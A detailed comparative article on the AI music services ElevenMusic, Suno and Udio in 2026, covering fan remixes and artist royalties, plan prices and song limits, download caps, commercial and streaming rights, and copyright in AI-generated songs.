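ElevenLabs argues that remixing brings artists closer to their listeners. A fan who remixes a song spends more time with it than one who plays it in the background, and may share the result with people who have never heard the original. New versions can keep people interested in an older song. Artists can also see what fans do with their music, which ElevenLabs calls a "continuous feedback loop". Derek Cournoyer, the company's music strategy lead, described the app as "a new gateway into DJing".

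Some musicians and managers agree. Amy Stroup, who records as Danger Twins, likes being able to hear an idea take shape and invite other people into the process. Stroup's manager, Kevin Jonas Sr., thinks fans want to feel part of the music and that this involvement builds a lasting audience. Both have a stake in the project because Danger Twins appears on the album. Neither they nor ElevenLabs offered figures on how many remixers later follow the original artist or play the original again.

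Under this payment system, a remix could also reduce the original artist's income. In the example above, if a remix became popular and took 5,000 of the original's 11,000 plays, the artist's payment would fall from $110 to $60, and the remixer, if eligible, would receive the other $50. ElevenLabs could prevent this by giving the artist part of what the remix earns, but it has not said publicly whether it does. A remix that sent new listeners to the original would leave the artist better off. The outcome depends largely on whether listeners can easily find the original from the remix, so the missing details about credit matter for income as well as recognition.

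Artists' objections to AI remixing have mostly concerned other services, and no prominent musician seems to have criticised ElevenMusic's remix feature by name. Spotify's planned tool for AI covers and remixes, due in early 2027, has attracted more attention. In *Do you really want a stranger remixing your record?*, Whittaker (2026) discusses the tool from a mixing engineer's point of view and describes "manual music makers" who are fighting back against self-described AI artists and who say that writing a prompt is no substitute for talent.

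The question in Whittaker's title is about control as much as talent. A musician and an engineer may spend days deciding how loud the vocals should be or how much echo the drums should have. A stranger who types "make it techno" discards most of those decisions in a minute, and the artist's name may still be on the result.

The usual reply is that artists can choose whether to take part and will be paid if they do. Hypebot's *Believe, TuneCore Artists Can Opt Into Spotify’s AI Remix Tool* (2026) reports one such agreement, which lets musicians who release songs through Believe or TuneCore join Spotify's scheme and earn royalties from fans' versions. Letting artists choose deals with consent, but it will not satisfy a musician who thinks the remixes are bad or that prompting takes no skill.

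At the April launch, before much of this debate, Cournoyer said ElevenLabs was building "with the artist and songwriter communities, not around them", and Hylton said artists and writers would keep ownership. Ownership is valuable, but it doesn't necessarily give artists a say in how remixes of their songs sound.

The French streaming service Deezer has taken a different approach. *Deezer launches a remix tool that does not use AI* (Constantin, 2026) describes Deezer's Remix Lab, which lets fans change songs with ordinary editing tools if the artist has agreed. Deezer pays royalties on every stream of the remix. Fans can do less with these tools than with an AI model, which can turn a ballad into techno from a single sentence. But Deezer's promise to artists about consent and royalties is clearer than the one ElevenLabs has made.

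### Fan remixes on Suno and Udio

In a review, Wieduwilt gives Suno, which has a larger community, the advantage on social features, but notes that Suno did not pay creators for plays on its service.

Suno plans to let fans remix songs by established artists. The Rundown AI's *Suno launches v6 with music partners and plans paid fan remixes* (2026) reports that artists would choose whether to include their catalogues and would be paid. As of 10 September, Suno had not given a firm launch date, a price for fans or a formula for paying artists.

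Some of the terms may follow from Suno's existing agreements. Its deal with Warner Music Group promises artists and songwriters control over whether and how AI products use their names, voices and compositions. A singer might let fans change a song's genre but not imitate the voice, or might refuse altogether. Suno's chief product officer, Jack Brody, says that the company's music partners already receive a share of revenue from v6 and that rights holders decide how to divide it. If fan remixes work the same way, an artist's earnings could depend more on their record contract than on any terms Suno announces.

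ElevenMusic had the advantage of opening remixing to the public first, in April. But most of its artists are little known, and fans have more reason to pay for a remix of a song they already love. ElevenLabs seems to have seen the same opportunity, since it announced a separate platform in September for remixing music by participating Universal artists (ElevenLabs, 2026).

Udio's plans are closer to what ElevenMusic already does. Udio users can remix songs and discover other people's, and the company's October 2025 agreement with Universal set out a subscription service for 2026 where fans could customise, stream and share music. Sharing would be limited to Udio itself. The Rundown AI suggests that this restriction could affect how much fans are willing to pay, because someone who makes a new version of a favourite song may want to play it outside the app.

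## Prices and song limits compared with Suno and Udio

The cheapest paid plan costs $9.99 a month on ElevenMusic and $10 on either Suno or Udio. The amount of music each plan includes is harder to compare because ElevenMusic counts tracks while Suno and Udio count credits, and a Suno credit covers a different amount of music than a Udio credit.

### ElevenMusic's plans at launch

On 1 April 2026, free ElevenMusic users could make up to seven songs a day. The Pro plan cost $9.99 a month or $95.90 a year. It allowed up to 500 tracks a month, and added more than 500 GB of storage and a wider choice of styles and moods, according to Music Business Worldwide.

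The free limit of seven songs a day adds up to 210 in a 30-day month, and Pro allowed about 2.4 times as many. For most people the gap was wider, since few would use all seven every day. Someone who opened the app only on weekends could make about 56 free songs a month, roughly a ninth of the Pro allowance. Pro subscribers could also make 50 songs in one afternoon.

At full use, a Pro track cost very little:

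monthly billing: $9.99 / 500 = 2.0 cents

annual billing: ($95.90 / 12) / 500 = 1.6 cents

The annual plan saves $23.98, or 20%, compared with twelve monthly payments, which total $119.88. It saves money only for subscribers who stay at least ten months, because nine monthly payments total $89.91, less than the annual price. A new subscriber who isn't sure about the app is better off starting with monthly billing, particularly as ElevenLabs changed the song limits soon after launch.

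### The limits after launch

By June, ElevenLabs had lowered the song limits on both plans. Its help page *Do I need to pay to use ElevenMusic?*, which covers the website and the iPhone app, lists five tracks a day on the free plan and 400 a month on Pro, down 29% and 20% respectively. The AI Musicpreneur review gives the same figures, along with 5 GB of storage for free users and 100 GB for subscribers. Pro storage had fallen by about four-fifths.

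The monthly price was still $9.99, according to White in the guide that ElevenLabs updated on 30 November. White does not give the song limits, so the evidence that they still apply in December is less direct. In September, Mulliner announced download allowances of five a day for free users and 400 a month for Pro. These allowances match the song limits on the help page and would let people download every song they made, which suggests that the limits had not changed by then.

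On these figures, a free user can make 150 songs in 30 days, and Pro allows about 2.7 times as many. Pro subscribers who use their full allowance now pay 2.5 cents per song on monthly billing. If the annual price has also stayed the same, they pay 2.0 cents on annual billing, which is what monthly subscribers paid at launch. The AI Musicpreneur review lists the annual plan at $7.99 a month, or $95.88 a year, within two cents of the launch price.

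The change raises the price per song by 25% for a subscriber who uses the whole allowance. Someone who makes 100 songs a month still pays about 10 cents each. Free users are more likely to notice the change, because they can quickly use up five songs in an evening of trying out ideas.

It is unclear what counts toward Pro's monthly limit of 400. According to the AI Musicpreneur review, a free user gets one version of a song per request, while a Pro subscriber can ask for up to four. ElevenLabs states the limit in tracks, which suggests that four versions use up four of the 400, so a subscriber who always asked for four would have 100 requests a month. But the review describes the allowance as 400 generations with up to four variations, which could mean as many as 1,600 versions at about 0.6 cents each. The calculations here count every version as a track, following ElevenLabs' wording.

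Storage is unlikely to be the main constraint. An uncompressed three-minute stereo song at CD-like quality takes up about 35 MB, so 5 GB would hold around 145 songs and 100 GB around 2,900. A Pro subscriber making 400 songs a month would need about seven months to fill 100 GB, and much longer if the app stores compressed files.

Pro also includes style packs, stem separation (splitting a song into its parts), cover art, song analytics and the chance to earn royalties. These may be a better reason to subscribe than the extra songs, at least for people who are happy with five a day.

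### How Suno's credits convert to songs

Suno gives free users 50 credits a day, enough for 10 songs according to Suno's *What type of plan do I have?* Each song therefore uses five credits. A prompt produces two songs and uses 10 credits, which matches the figures in *Complete Guide to Suno Usage and Subscription*, an unofficial guide on sunohk.pages.dev.

The same rate applies to the paid plans. Suno's *Spring Sale*, the company's pricing page in April, listed 2,500 credits a month for Pro, or up to 500 songs, and 10,000 for Premier, or up to 2,000. The cost of a song at full use is:

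cost per song = 5 × monthly price / monthly credits

On monthly billing, this gives 2.0 cents for Pro at $10 and 1.5 cents for Premier at $30. On annual billing, it gives 1.6 and 1.2 cents.

Five credits a song is an average that may not hold for every feature. Blanco (2026) reached the same figure in *¿Cuánto cuesta Suno en 2026?*, a Spanish-language guide to the plans, by dividing 50 credits by 10 songs. Blanco warned that extending a song, remixing it or uploading audio might use a different number of credits, and found no official list of the credits each action uses.

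Suno's free plan allows ten songs a day, or 300 in a 30-day month, so a Pro subscriber gets only about 1.7 times as many as a free user who makes all ten every day. Better reasons to pay include commercial rights and a better model. In April, free users had v4.5-all and subscribers had v5.5. By November, free users had only v6-mini, while subscribers had v6 and v6-wild, according to CostBench's *Suno Free Plan 2026* (2026).

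Unused subscription credits do not carry over to the next month, but Suno's *When will I get more credits?* says subscribers who run out early get the same 50 credits a day as free users until their monthly allowance renews. If a Pro subscriber spent all 2,500 credits in the first 10 days, the daily credits would cover another 200 songs over the next 20 days, for a total of 700 songs for $10, or 1.4 cents each. ElevenLabs lists no similar fallback for ElevenMusic.

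Suno subscribers can also buy more credits, but these cost about twice as much as the ones in the plan. In May, Suno's App Store listing offered 500 credits for $4, or 4.0 cents a song. The largest pack, 4,000 credits for $30, was only slightly cheaper at 3.75 cents a song. A Pro subscriber who wanted 1,000 songs in a month would need another 2,500 credits, costing $20 in smaller packs. The total would be $30, the same price as Premier, which includes 2,000 songs. Purchased credits never expire, but buyers need an active subscription to use them.

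### Checking the October report of Suno's prices

Blanco's guide, published on 16 October, lists 50 free credits a day, Pro at $8 a month with 2,500 credits and Premier at $24 with 10,000. These figures are correct, but the two prices require paying for a year in advance.

Suno's April pricing page lists the same $8 and $24, with annual savings of $24 and $72. The monthly-billing prices follow from these:

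Pro: (12 × $8 + $24) / 12 = $10

Premier: (12 × $24 + $72) / 12 = $30

Suno's pricing page selects annual billing by default, as RGB.ir's *Suno, the AI songwriting tool* found by reading the page's code. A customer who switches to monthly billing pays 25% more than the price first shown. The two billing options also explain why price-comparison sites list different prices for the same Pro plan. *Suno Reviews, Pricing & Alternatives*, on Tools.us.org, gives $8 after a check on 5 November, while Toolradar's *Suno Pricing 2026* (2026) gives $10 after a check on 21 November.

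In April, Suno promoted the annual price as a spring sale with 20% off the first year. By June, the company had renamed the page *Start making music for free* and removed the sale heading, but the prices and savings were the same. Blanco still found a 20% discount in October. The discounted rate is effectively Suno's normal annual price.

On 21 November, Toolradar found a Suno plan called Platinum that the October report does not include. It costs $120 a month for 15,000 song credits and 20,000 visual credits. Suno had launched Visuals, a tool that makes video clips and lyric videos for songs, on 17 November (Brody, 2026, *Introducing Visuals*). The Tools.us.org check on 5 November found only two paid plans, Pro and Premier, so Suno probably introduced Platinum with Visuals or shortly before it.

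Platinum's 15,000 song credits would make 3,000 songs at 4.0 cents each if they convert at the usual rate. Premier costs 1.5 cents a song, so Platinum is poor value for someone who wants only music. Most of the extra money presumably pays for video. CostBench listed only three Suno plans in November, so Toolradar's check is the only evidence for Platinum's price and contents.

### Udio's credits

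Each Udio request produces two songs. The pair uses two credits if the songs are 32 seconds long and four if they are 130 seconds long, according to Udio's *Credits and credit limits*. The longer songs are better value because each credit gives 65 seconds of music instead of 32. Extending, remixing or editing a song also produces a pair and uses credits, but trimming is free.

A three-minute song on Udio takes more than one request. A user could make two 130-second songs for four credits, choose one, and extend it with another 130-second request for four more. The finished song would cost eight credits, including the rejected versions. Udio's $10 Standard plan has 2,400 credits a month, enough for 300 such songs at 3.3 cents each. Suno Pro provides enough credits for 250 songs at 4.0 cents each if the user keeps one song from every pair.

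According to Udio, free users get 10 credits a day and can draw on another 100 during the month once they have spent the day's 10, for a maximum of 400 credits over 30 days. They can make only three 130-second songs a day, or about 90 a month, however many credits they have left. Other websites often misreport the credit allowance. *Udio pricing 2026* (Adi, 2026) describes it as 100 credits a month with a limit of 10 a day, and RGB.ir's *Udio, and the downloads that were switched off* also treats 100 as the monthly maximum.

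Unusually, Udio's more expensive paid plan gives less music for the money. Standard costs $10 for 2,400 credits, or 0.42 cents each, while Pro costs $30 for 6,000, or 0.50 cents each. Udio's *Introducing Subscriptions and Inpainting* listed 1,200 credits for $10 and 4,800 for $30, so Pro subscribers originally paid a quarter less per credit than Standard subscribers. After its October 2025 agreement with Universal, Udio doubled the Standard allowance but raised the Pro allowance by only a quarter. Pro subscribers still get early access to new features and can make more songs at the same time, but a user who needs no more than 2,400 credits has little reason to pay three times as much.

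Udio also sells extra credits that never expire. Adi lists 100 for $3 and 1,000 for $25, several times the subscription rate. Upgrading halfway through a busy month is cheaper. In an example from Udio's *Changing or canceling your subscription*, a subscriber who moves from Standard to Pro on 15 June pays $15 for the rest of the month and gets $5 back for the unused half of Standard, so the upgrade costs $10. The subscriber can then return to Standard for July. Udio's seven-day free trial is less useful for a busy month because trial users keep the free plan's credit limits.

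### The plans in April and December

The December figures below come from the latest available price checks, which date from November. ElevenMusic's song limits are the exception and come from the help page. RGB.ir checked Udio's Standard plan on 22 November, and CostBench's *Udio Free Plan 2026* (2026) listed Udio's Pro plan at $30 the same month. The cost per song is based on monthly billing and full use of the allowance.

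| Plan | Price | Limit in April 2026 | Limit in December 2026 | Cost per song in December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ElevenMusic Free | $0 | 7 songs a day | 5 songs a day | Free |
| ElevenMusic Pro | $9.99 a month or $95.90 a year | 500 songs a month | 400 songs a month | 2.5 cents |
| Suno Free | $0 | 50 credits a day (10 songs) | 50 credits a day (10 songs) | Free |
| Suno Pro | $10 a month or $96 a year | 2,500 credits a month (500 songs) | 2,500 credits a month (500 songs) | 2.0 cents |
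| Suno Premier | $30 a month or $288 a year | 10,000 credits a month (2,000 songs) | 10,000 credits a month (2,000 songs) | 1.5 cents |
| Suno Platinum | $120 a month | Not listed | 15,000 song credits a month (about 3,000 songs) | 4.0 cents, counting nothing for video |
| Udio Free | $0 | 10 credits a day, plus 100 a month | 10 credits a day, plus 100 a month | Free |
| Udio Standard | $10 a month or $96 a year | 2,400 credits a month (1,200 songs of 130 seconds) | 2,400 credits a month (1,200 songs of 130 seconds) | 0.8 cents |
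| Udio Pro | $30 a month or $288 a year | 6,000 credits a month (3,000 songs of 130 seconds) | 6,000 credits a month (3,000 songs of 130 seconds) | 1.0 cent |

In April, ElevenMusic Pro and Suno Pro each offered 500 songs for about $10, with prices within a cent of each other. ElevenLabs has since reduced its allowance while Suno has not, so Suno Pro subscribers can now make a quarter more songs for the same money. Free users could make ten songs a day on Suno and seven on ElevenMusic in April, and Suno's free allowance is now twice ElevenMusic's.

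Udio costs the least per song, but its songs are shorter and users cannot download them. The price gap is smaller per minute of music. If every ElevenMusic and Suno song lasts three minutes, a minute costs 0.83 cents on ElevenMusic Pro, 0.67 cents on Suno Pro and 0.38 cents on Udio Standard.

### Costs for a light user and a heavy user

Someone who makes 20 songs a month, perhaps for birthdays and jokes among friends, can use any of the three free plans by spreading the songs over a few days. This would take four days on ElevenMusic and two on Suno. At that volume, ElevenMusic's Pro plan would cost 50 cents a song, or 40 cents with an annual plan, so the only reason for a light user to subscribe would be the other features.

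A user who makes 400 songs a month pays about 2.5 cents a song on any of the three $10 plans. Prices differ more above 400 songs and at some levels below it. The next table shows the cheapest plan that covers each number of songs, with monthly billing and no extra credits. It assumes that free users spread their songs over the month and that Udio users make 130-second songs.

| Songs a month | ElevenMusic | Suno | Udio |
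|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Free | Free | Free |
| 200 | $9.99 | Free | $10 |
| 400 | $9.99 | $10 | $10 |
| 1,000 | Over the limit | $30 | $10 |
| 2,000 | Over the limit | $30 | $30 |

ElevenMusic's free plan allowed 210 songs at launch but now allows 150, so a user who wants 200 would now have to subscribe. A producer who needs 1,000 songs cannot get them from a single ElevenMusic subscription.

Most heavy users throw away much of what they make, so the cost of a song they keep is higher:

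cost per song kept = monthly price / (songs made × share kept)

An ElevenMusic subscriber who makes 400 songs in a month and keeps one in 20 pays 50 cents for each of the 20 songs kept. The light user would pay the same per song on Pro if they kept every song. A small difference in the price per generation therefore matters less than how often the model produces a song worth keeping. If one service took 10 attempts to produce a good song and another took 20, the second would have to charge half as much per attempt to cost the same per good song.

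### Web and App Store prices

ElevenMusic seems to cost the same on the web and on the iPhone. Music Business Worldwide's launch report gave the app's price as $9.99 a month, and White gives the same figure for the whole service. Udio's web and iPhone prices also matched when its iPhone app came out in May 2025, at $10 for Standard and $30 for Pro, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Udio’s mobile app launches on iOS*.

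Suno's App Store prices are a little less consistent. In May 2026, the listing had Pro at $10 a month or $96 a year, as on the web, but annual Premier cost $289, a dollar more than on Suno's site. It also had two other Pro entries at $13, and didn't show which customers see which price. The $13 price may be an older one or a test. It is 30% above the web price, which would roughly offset the commission Apple has traditionally charged on app sales. Anyone offered Pro at $13 on a phone may find it cheaper on the website.

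### Charging by the minute

When ElevenLabs offered the Eleven Music model only through its main website, it limited users by minutes of audio rather than by number of songs. ElevenLabs' *Eleven Music v1 Terms* allowed free users to generate up to 11 minutes a month, with no downloads, and gave 30 minutes to subscribers on Starter, the lowest paid plan. More expensive plans had higher limits.

Eleven minutes is enough for three songs of three minutes each. At launch, a free ElevenMusic user could make 210 songs of that length in a month, or 630 minutes, which is 57 times as much. The later limit of five songs a day still allows 450 minutes a month. Users also no longer had to weigh a song's length against their allowance.

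Counting minutes suits people who need short pieces. The old free allowance would have covered 22 jingles of 30 seconds, whereas the app counts each jingle as a whole song. Counting minutes also matches ElevenLabs' costs more closely, since a longer song generally takes more computing. A limit on songs gives users no reason to keep them short, and ElevenLabs bears the extra cost. ElevenCreative still charges by use, though now in ElevenLabs credits.

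### Who the plans seem to be for

None of the three companies explains how it chose its limits, so what follows is inference from the numbers.

ElevenMusic's plans look designed for hobbyists and songwriters. At three minutes each, 400 songs a month add up to 20 hours of music, far more than most people would want to release or even listen to, but enough for someone who tries a dozen versions of an idea most evenings. The app has only one paid plan, and a company that makes music in bulk would need a larger one. ElevenLabs probably wants such companies to use ElevenCreative, which has plans up to enterprise level.

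Suno covers a wider range with a single service, from a free plan large enough for regular use to paid plans of $10 to $120. Premier's 2,000 songs would take 100 hours to play, so the plan makes sense for people who produce music professionally or run several channels. The video credits added in Platinum seem aimed at the same customers. Suno can perhaps afford to give away ten songs a day because free users get v6-mini, which is probably cheaper to run than the full model. ElevenLabs made Music v2.5 the default in ElevenMusic and did not announce a smaller model for free users, so each free song may cost the company more.

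That could be why ElevenLabs lowered the free limit from seven to five, but other reasons are also plausible. A lower limit makes it harder to flood the app's feed with low-quality tracks and gives keen users a reason to subscribe sooner. A daily limit also encourages people to come back, which helps because the app is meant for listening to other users' music as well as making your own.

Udio probably raised its allowances to compensate existing customers for the loss of downloads. It made both changes at the same time, and also gave every subscriber 1,000 extra credits that never expire. The larger allowances seem less likely to be meant to attract professional producers, who would have little use for 3,000 songs a month that they cannot download.

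## Downloading songs and using them commercially

A company can let users download a song, earn money from it, or release it on a streaming service such as Spotify, and it can grant one of these three permissions without the others. For example, ElevenLabs' *Music Terms* (9 October 2026) allow free users of the main ElevenLabs platform to put a song in an online advertisement but not to download it.

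### Saving the file

ElevenMusic began as a place to publish music, and exporting it came second. Music Business Worldwide's report on the launch doesn't mention downloads. By June, ElevenLabs' help page listed 10 high-quality WAV downloads a month among the benefits of Pro, and Roques gives the same number. WAV files normally keep all the sound data, while MP3s discard some to save space. The phrase "high-quality" suggests the app may also have offered compressed files, but neither source lists any.

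The AI Musicpreneur presented this as a strength in its April issue, which ElevenMusic sponsored. It argued that most AI music tools "stop at the download" and leave the user to find a distributor, whereas ElevenMusic users could publish and earn in the same place. That suited people who wanted an audience inside the app, but it was little help to anyone who needed a soundtrack for a video.

On 11 September, ElevenLabs began allowing free users five lossless downloads a day and Pro subscribers 400 a month, 40 times the old Pro limit for WAV files.

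Users cannot download tracks that reference other artists' songs. This restriction covers remixes and probably also new songs that use someone else's recording as a guide, though Mulliner gives no examples. A secondary report of the app's terms says that adaptations of uploaded music stay inside ElevenMusic. If that includes the user's own uploads, a musician who improves a demo in Composer could not download the result. The September announcement mentions only other artists' songs, so a musician could check by trying one download before putting a whole album through the app.

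### Suno's download caps

Suno, by contrast, announced download caps eight days earlier. In the spring, free users could download MP3s for non-commercial use, and subscribers could also download WAV files, according to Suno's *Royalty Free Music*. Subscribers had no download limit. Suno's *An update to our downloads policy and Terms of Service* (2026), published on 10 August, set caps from 3 September of 20 downloads a month on Pro and 60 on Premier.

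Suno's free users get seven trial downloads in total, and these never renew. New users may not get any. Mubert's *Suno Download Limits* says that only free accounts opened before 3 September have them, and Dynamoi's *Can You Sell Suno Music?* lists the free plan as streaming and sharing only. Suno, however, says that "each free account" comes with up to seven. Mubert sells a competing music generator, so it has an interest in making Suno look strict, but someone opening a free account now can't be sure of getting the trial downloads.

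According to Suno's *Upcoming Changes FAQ*, each song uses one download, whatever the format, and its stems are included. Repeat downloads of the same song and failed attempts do not count. Unused downloads do not carry over to the next month. Subscribers can buy extra downloads, but the FAQ gives no price.

The caps also apply to songs made before September. A Pro subscriber with 500 old songs who downloaded none of them in the 24 days between the announcement and the deadline would need 25 months to download them all, and could download no new songs during that time. Suno said in its FAQ that people who had already paid for a year of unlimited downloads could cancel.

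Suno says the caps will make it "harder for bad actors to mass-export music", while everyone can still listen and share on the service. The caps do obstruct mass exporting, but Premier subscribers can still download without limit from Suno Studio. Someone who fills streaming services with thousands of tracks could presumably afford $30 a month for Premier, so the limits may bother an ordinary Pro subscriber more than a determined spammer.

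ElevenLabs announced its more generous allowance the week after Suno's caps began. It appears to have timed the announcement to attract Suno's unhappy subscribers, though it has not said so.

### Udio's closed service

Udio users cannot download songs on any plan. The restriction began on 29 October 2025, when Udio settled with Universal, according to element59's *Terms of Service* (2026), which were written for another music platform. Kowalski's *Best AI Music Generators 2026* (2026), updated on 13 November, still describes downloads as frozen.

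Udio also stopped giving users ownership of their songs. Sacra's *AI Music Ownership Versus Licensing* argues that customers now have to consider both sound quality, once the main question, and whether the file can become "an economic asset outside Udio". The change matters much less to someone who makes songs to play to friends in the app.

### Cost per downloadable song

The cost of each download, if a subscriber uses the whole allowance, is:

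cost per download = monthly price / downloads a month

For ElevenMusic Pro, this gives $9.99 / 400, or 2.5 cents. For Suno Pro it gives $10 / 20, and for Suno Premier $30 / 60, both of which are 50 cents. Annual billing lowers these figures to 2.0 cents for ElevenMusic Pro and 40 cents for both Suno plans.

| Plan | Downloads in spring 2026 | Downloads in December 2026 | Cost per download in spring | Cost per download in December |
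|---|---|---|---|---|
| ElevenMusic Free | None listed | 5 a day | None listed | Free |
| ElevenMusic Pro | 10 WAV files a month | 400 a month | $1.00 per WAV file | 2.5 cents |
| Suno Free | MP3s for non-commercial use | Up to 7 in total | Free | Free |
| Suno Pro | No cap | 20 a month | 2.0 cents for 500 songs | 50 cents |
| Suno Premier | No cap | 60 a month, with no cap in Studio | 1.5 cents for 2,000 songs | 50 cents outside Studio |
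| Udio, all plans | None | None | No downloads | No downloads |

In the spring, a lossless file from ElevenMusic cost about 50 times as much as a download from Suno Pro, but now a Suno download costs 20 times as much as one from ElevenMusic.

Few people want to save everything they make, though, which narrows the gap. A user who keeps one song in 20 pays 50 cents per song kept on ElevenMusic Pro. On Suno Pro, the same user would want to keep 25 of 500 songs but could download only 20, also at 50 cents each.

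Suno's download cap makes it expensive for people who keep more songs. Someone who wants 40 files a month pays 25 cents per file on ElevenMusic Pro. On Suno, they would have to buy extra downloads or pay for Premier, which works out to 75 cents per file. A hobbyist who wants one song a week can stay on ElevenMusic's free plan indefinitely, while Suno's seven trial downloads would last less than two months.

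### Earning money from a song

ElevenMusic offered users royalties from the start, but only for plays inside the app. Users could earn royalties without downloading a song, but this did not give them permission to use the song in an advertisement or a monetised video.

In a guide from the middle of the year, *ElevenMusic, ElevenCreative Music, and ElevenAPI*, ElevenLabs described ElevenMusic's main purpose as "personal music creation and community". It directed anyone who needed "commercially usable music" for videos to ElevenCreative, a separate product. Both products ran on Music v2, so song quality was not the reason for directing them there.

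The September announcement was more generous but vague. In it, Mulliner tells users that they have rights to what they make on every plan, including the free one, and that they keep those rights if they cancel or downgrade. But according to a footnote, "rights and commercial use vary by subscription tier", so free users have some rights, though not necessarily the right to make money from their songs.

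According to the secondary report of the app's terms, users may use free songs commercially if they add the credit "Made with ElevenMusic". This would match ElevenLabs' main platform, where free users must add a credit such as "Created in collaboration with ElevenLabs" to commercial songs. But the main platform's terms can't stand in for the app's, because the two products have different rules. Free users can download five files a day from ElevenMusic but none from the main platform.

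ElevenLabs has also loosened the main platform's terms considerably since the spring. In April, free users had no commercial rights. Subscribers on Starter and Creator, the two cheapest paid plans, could post songs on social media but could not use them in podcasts, sponsored posts, advertisements or work for clients. Users on all the standard plans had to credit ElevenLabs. By October, every plan allowed "all online and offline commercial use" except in film, television, radio and larger video games, and only free users had to credit the company.

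Suno has always limited commercial use to subscribers. In June, it still offered them commercial rights to "new songs made", so the rights depended on the plan a person had when generating the song. Suno now gives those rights for any song that a person downloads "as a paying subscriber".

Read literally, the new wording means that someone who made a good song on the free plan could get commercial rights to it by subscribing and then downloading it. A subscriber who makes fifty songs and cancels before downloading them would still have the songs in the account, but any later downloads would fall under the free plan's limits and carry no commercial rights. Subscribers who plan to cancel can get commercial rights to more of their songs by using up the month's downloads first.

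### Releasing a song on a streaming service

Some plans allow commercial use but not releasing songs on streaming services. In October, a subscriber to ElevenLabs' Starter plan could use a song in a company's online advertisement but needed at least the Creator plan to put it on Spotify. The same rule already applied in April.

For ElevenMusic, the secondary report says that only songs made on Pro may go to streaming services. Users probably need to subscribe before making a song they want to release there. On the main platform, upgrading extends the new plan's rights to songs already in the account, but Mulliner says that ElevenMusic rights attach "the moment you create a track". A free user who makes a promising song and then pays for Pro might therefore have to make a new version of it.

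To get a song onto Spotify, independent musicians normally have to use a distributor, a company that delivers recordings to streaming services and collects the royalties. Distributors set their own conditions, so permission from the company that made the model is not enough. On 30 April, the French music company Believe announced that it and its distributor TuneCore would block AI-generated tracks from unlicensed platforms, Music Business Worldwide reported.

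Believe signed a licensing agreement with ElevenLabs at the same time, so it should accept songs from ElevenMusic. It is less clear whether it will accept songs from Suno. Suno developed its v6 models with Warner Music Group, but Believe may not consider it a licensed platform on the basis of an agreement with one large company. Believe might also treat songs from Suno's older models differently from those made with v6. TuneCore can reject a song even if Suno permits its commercial use, so Suno subscribers who use TuneCore would be safer asking it before they plan a release around a song.

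To enforce its block, a distributor has to know where a track came from, and the simplest way to find out is to ask. The platform element59 requires uploaders to describe truthfully how AI was involved in each track and to provide proof of a commercial licence. The audio may not reveal a track's origin, as ElevenLabs does not guarantee that every song carries a watermark. ElevenLabs also makes users responsible for following each streaming service's rules on labelling AI music. Someone who hides a track's origin may get it past a distributor for a while, but would be breaking those rules.

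### One song for YouTube and Spotify

Suppose a hobbyist wants to turn a few of their own verses about a family holiday into a three-minute song. They plan to use it in a YouTube video that carries advertisements and would also like to put it on Spotify. YouTube's *What kind of content can I monetise?* requires creators to have commercial rights to all the sound and pictures in a monetised video, so a personal-use licence is not enough.

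In April, Suno was the easiest choice. The hobbyist could subscribe to Suno's Pro plan for $10, make the song, download it and use it in both places. ElevenMusic offered no equally clear way to do this, and ElevenLabs' advice pointed towards ElevenCreative. ElevenCreative's Creator plan allowed a Spotify release, but ElevenLabs listed "unsponsored visual media content" only for its own Pro plan and above. Udio had already disabled downloads, so the hobbyist could not have used a Udio song in either place.

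By December, ElevenMusic had caught up with Suno, provided that the secondary report of its terms is right.

| Plan in December 2026 | Save the song | Use it in the monetised video | Put it on Spotify |
|---|---|---|---|
| ElevenMusic Free | Yes | Reportedly yes, with a credit | Reportedly no |
| ElevenMusic Pro | Yes | Reportedly yes | Reportedly yes |
| Suno Free | Up to 7 songs, perhaps only on older accounts | No | No |
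| Suno Pro | Yes, as one of 20 a month | Yes | Yes |
| Udio, all plans | No | No | No |

The hobbyist would pay about $10 for a month of either Pro plan. Suno's cap of 20 downloads doesn't matter for one song. ElevenMusic is the better choice for someone who wants only the video, because its free plan may be enough. For Spotify, the better choice could depend on the distributor, and ElevenMusic has an advantage with TuneCore because of Believe's agreement with ElevenLabs.

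The hobbyist should also start with a prompt and the original verses rather than a remix of another artist's song, because ElevenMusic doesn't let users export those remixes, even on Pro.

### The right to use a song and copyright in it

A hobbyist who puts an AI-generated song on Spotify has a weaker legal position than a copyright owner. The hobbyist has a contract in which ElevenLabs or Suno agrees to certain uses of the song, but that contract binds only the parties to it. A copyright owner can also stop people who never agreed to anything from copying the work.

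The difference appears when someone else takes the song from Spotify and puts it in their own video. The hobbyist's contract with ElevenLabs doesn't help, because the copier isn't a party to it. A claim for copying requires copyright, and most of the song may not have any.

US copyright law protects only what a human has created. In a January 2025 report, the US Copyright Office concluded that prompts alone do not give users enough control over the result to make them its authors. The Office does accept copyright in the human parts of a work, and in the creative way a person selects, arranges or changes AI material. It decides case by case, and applicants must disclose any substantial AI-generated content and exclude it from their claim.

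A song can have two copyrights, one in the composition, including the lyrics, and one in the recording. The hobbyist wrote the verses and so owns the copyright in them. The model generated the melody, singing and instruments, and a prompt asking for "gentle folk, female vocal" probably does not make the hobbyist their author. If it doesn't, a stranger would be free to reuse the backing music but not the verses.

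Rearranging a song's sections in Composer could count as human arrangement, though copyright might protect only their order. Regenerating the chorus ten times and picking the best one is weaker evidence of authorship, since the model still generates every version. Someone who wants a stronger claim could compose the melody, record the vocals or play an instrument over the generated track.

The companies' own wording allows for the possibility that a song has no copyright. Dynamoi points out that Suno's help centre told subscribers that they "own the songs" but also that the material "may not be eligible for copyright protection". ElevenLabs writes that users keep all rights in their songs "as between you and ElevenLabs". This means that the company will not claim the song, but the user still has no copyright in the melody if the law gives it to nobody.

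People can still make money from music that has no copyright protection. The Decoder's *Elevenlabs now lets you sell AI music you don't own* describes one way to do this, the Music Marketplace, where customers buy licences for social media, paid marketing or offline use. The customer gets a convenient file and clear permission to use it. But the seller may be unable to stop others from copying the track, so it is a poor choice for a company that wants a tune nobody else can use. The AI Musicpreneur says that AI-generated music has no copyright protection in the United States. That is right for a song made entirely from a prompt, but too broad for one with human lyrics.

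The maker of a new song can still face claims from other people even if the song has no copyright of its own. The model could produce a melody close to an existing one, and permission from ElevenLabs does not replace permission from the earlier song's owner. The terms of ElevenLabs' main platform forbid users to put artists' names, song titles or recognisable lyrics in prompts, and make them responsible for checking each song before they release it. A hobbyist has no practical way to compare a tune with every published song, but would still have to answer a complaint.

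## Where the training music comes from: licences and lawsuits

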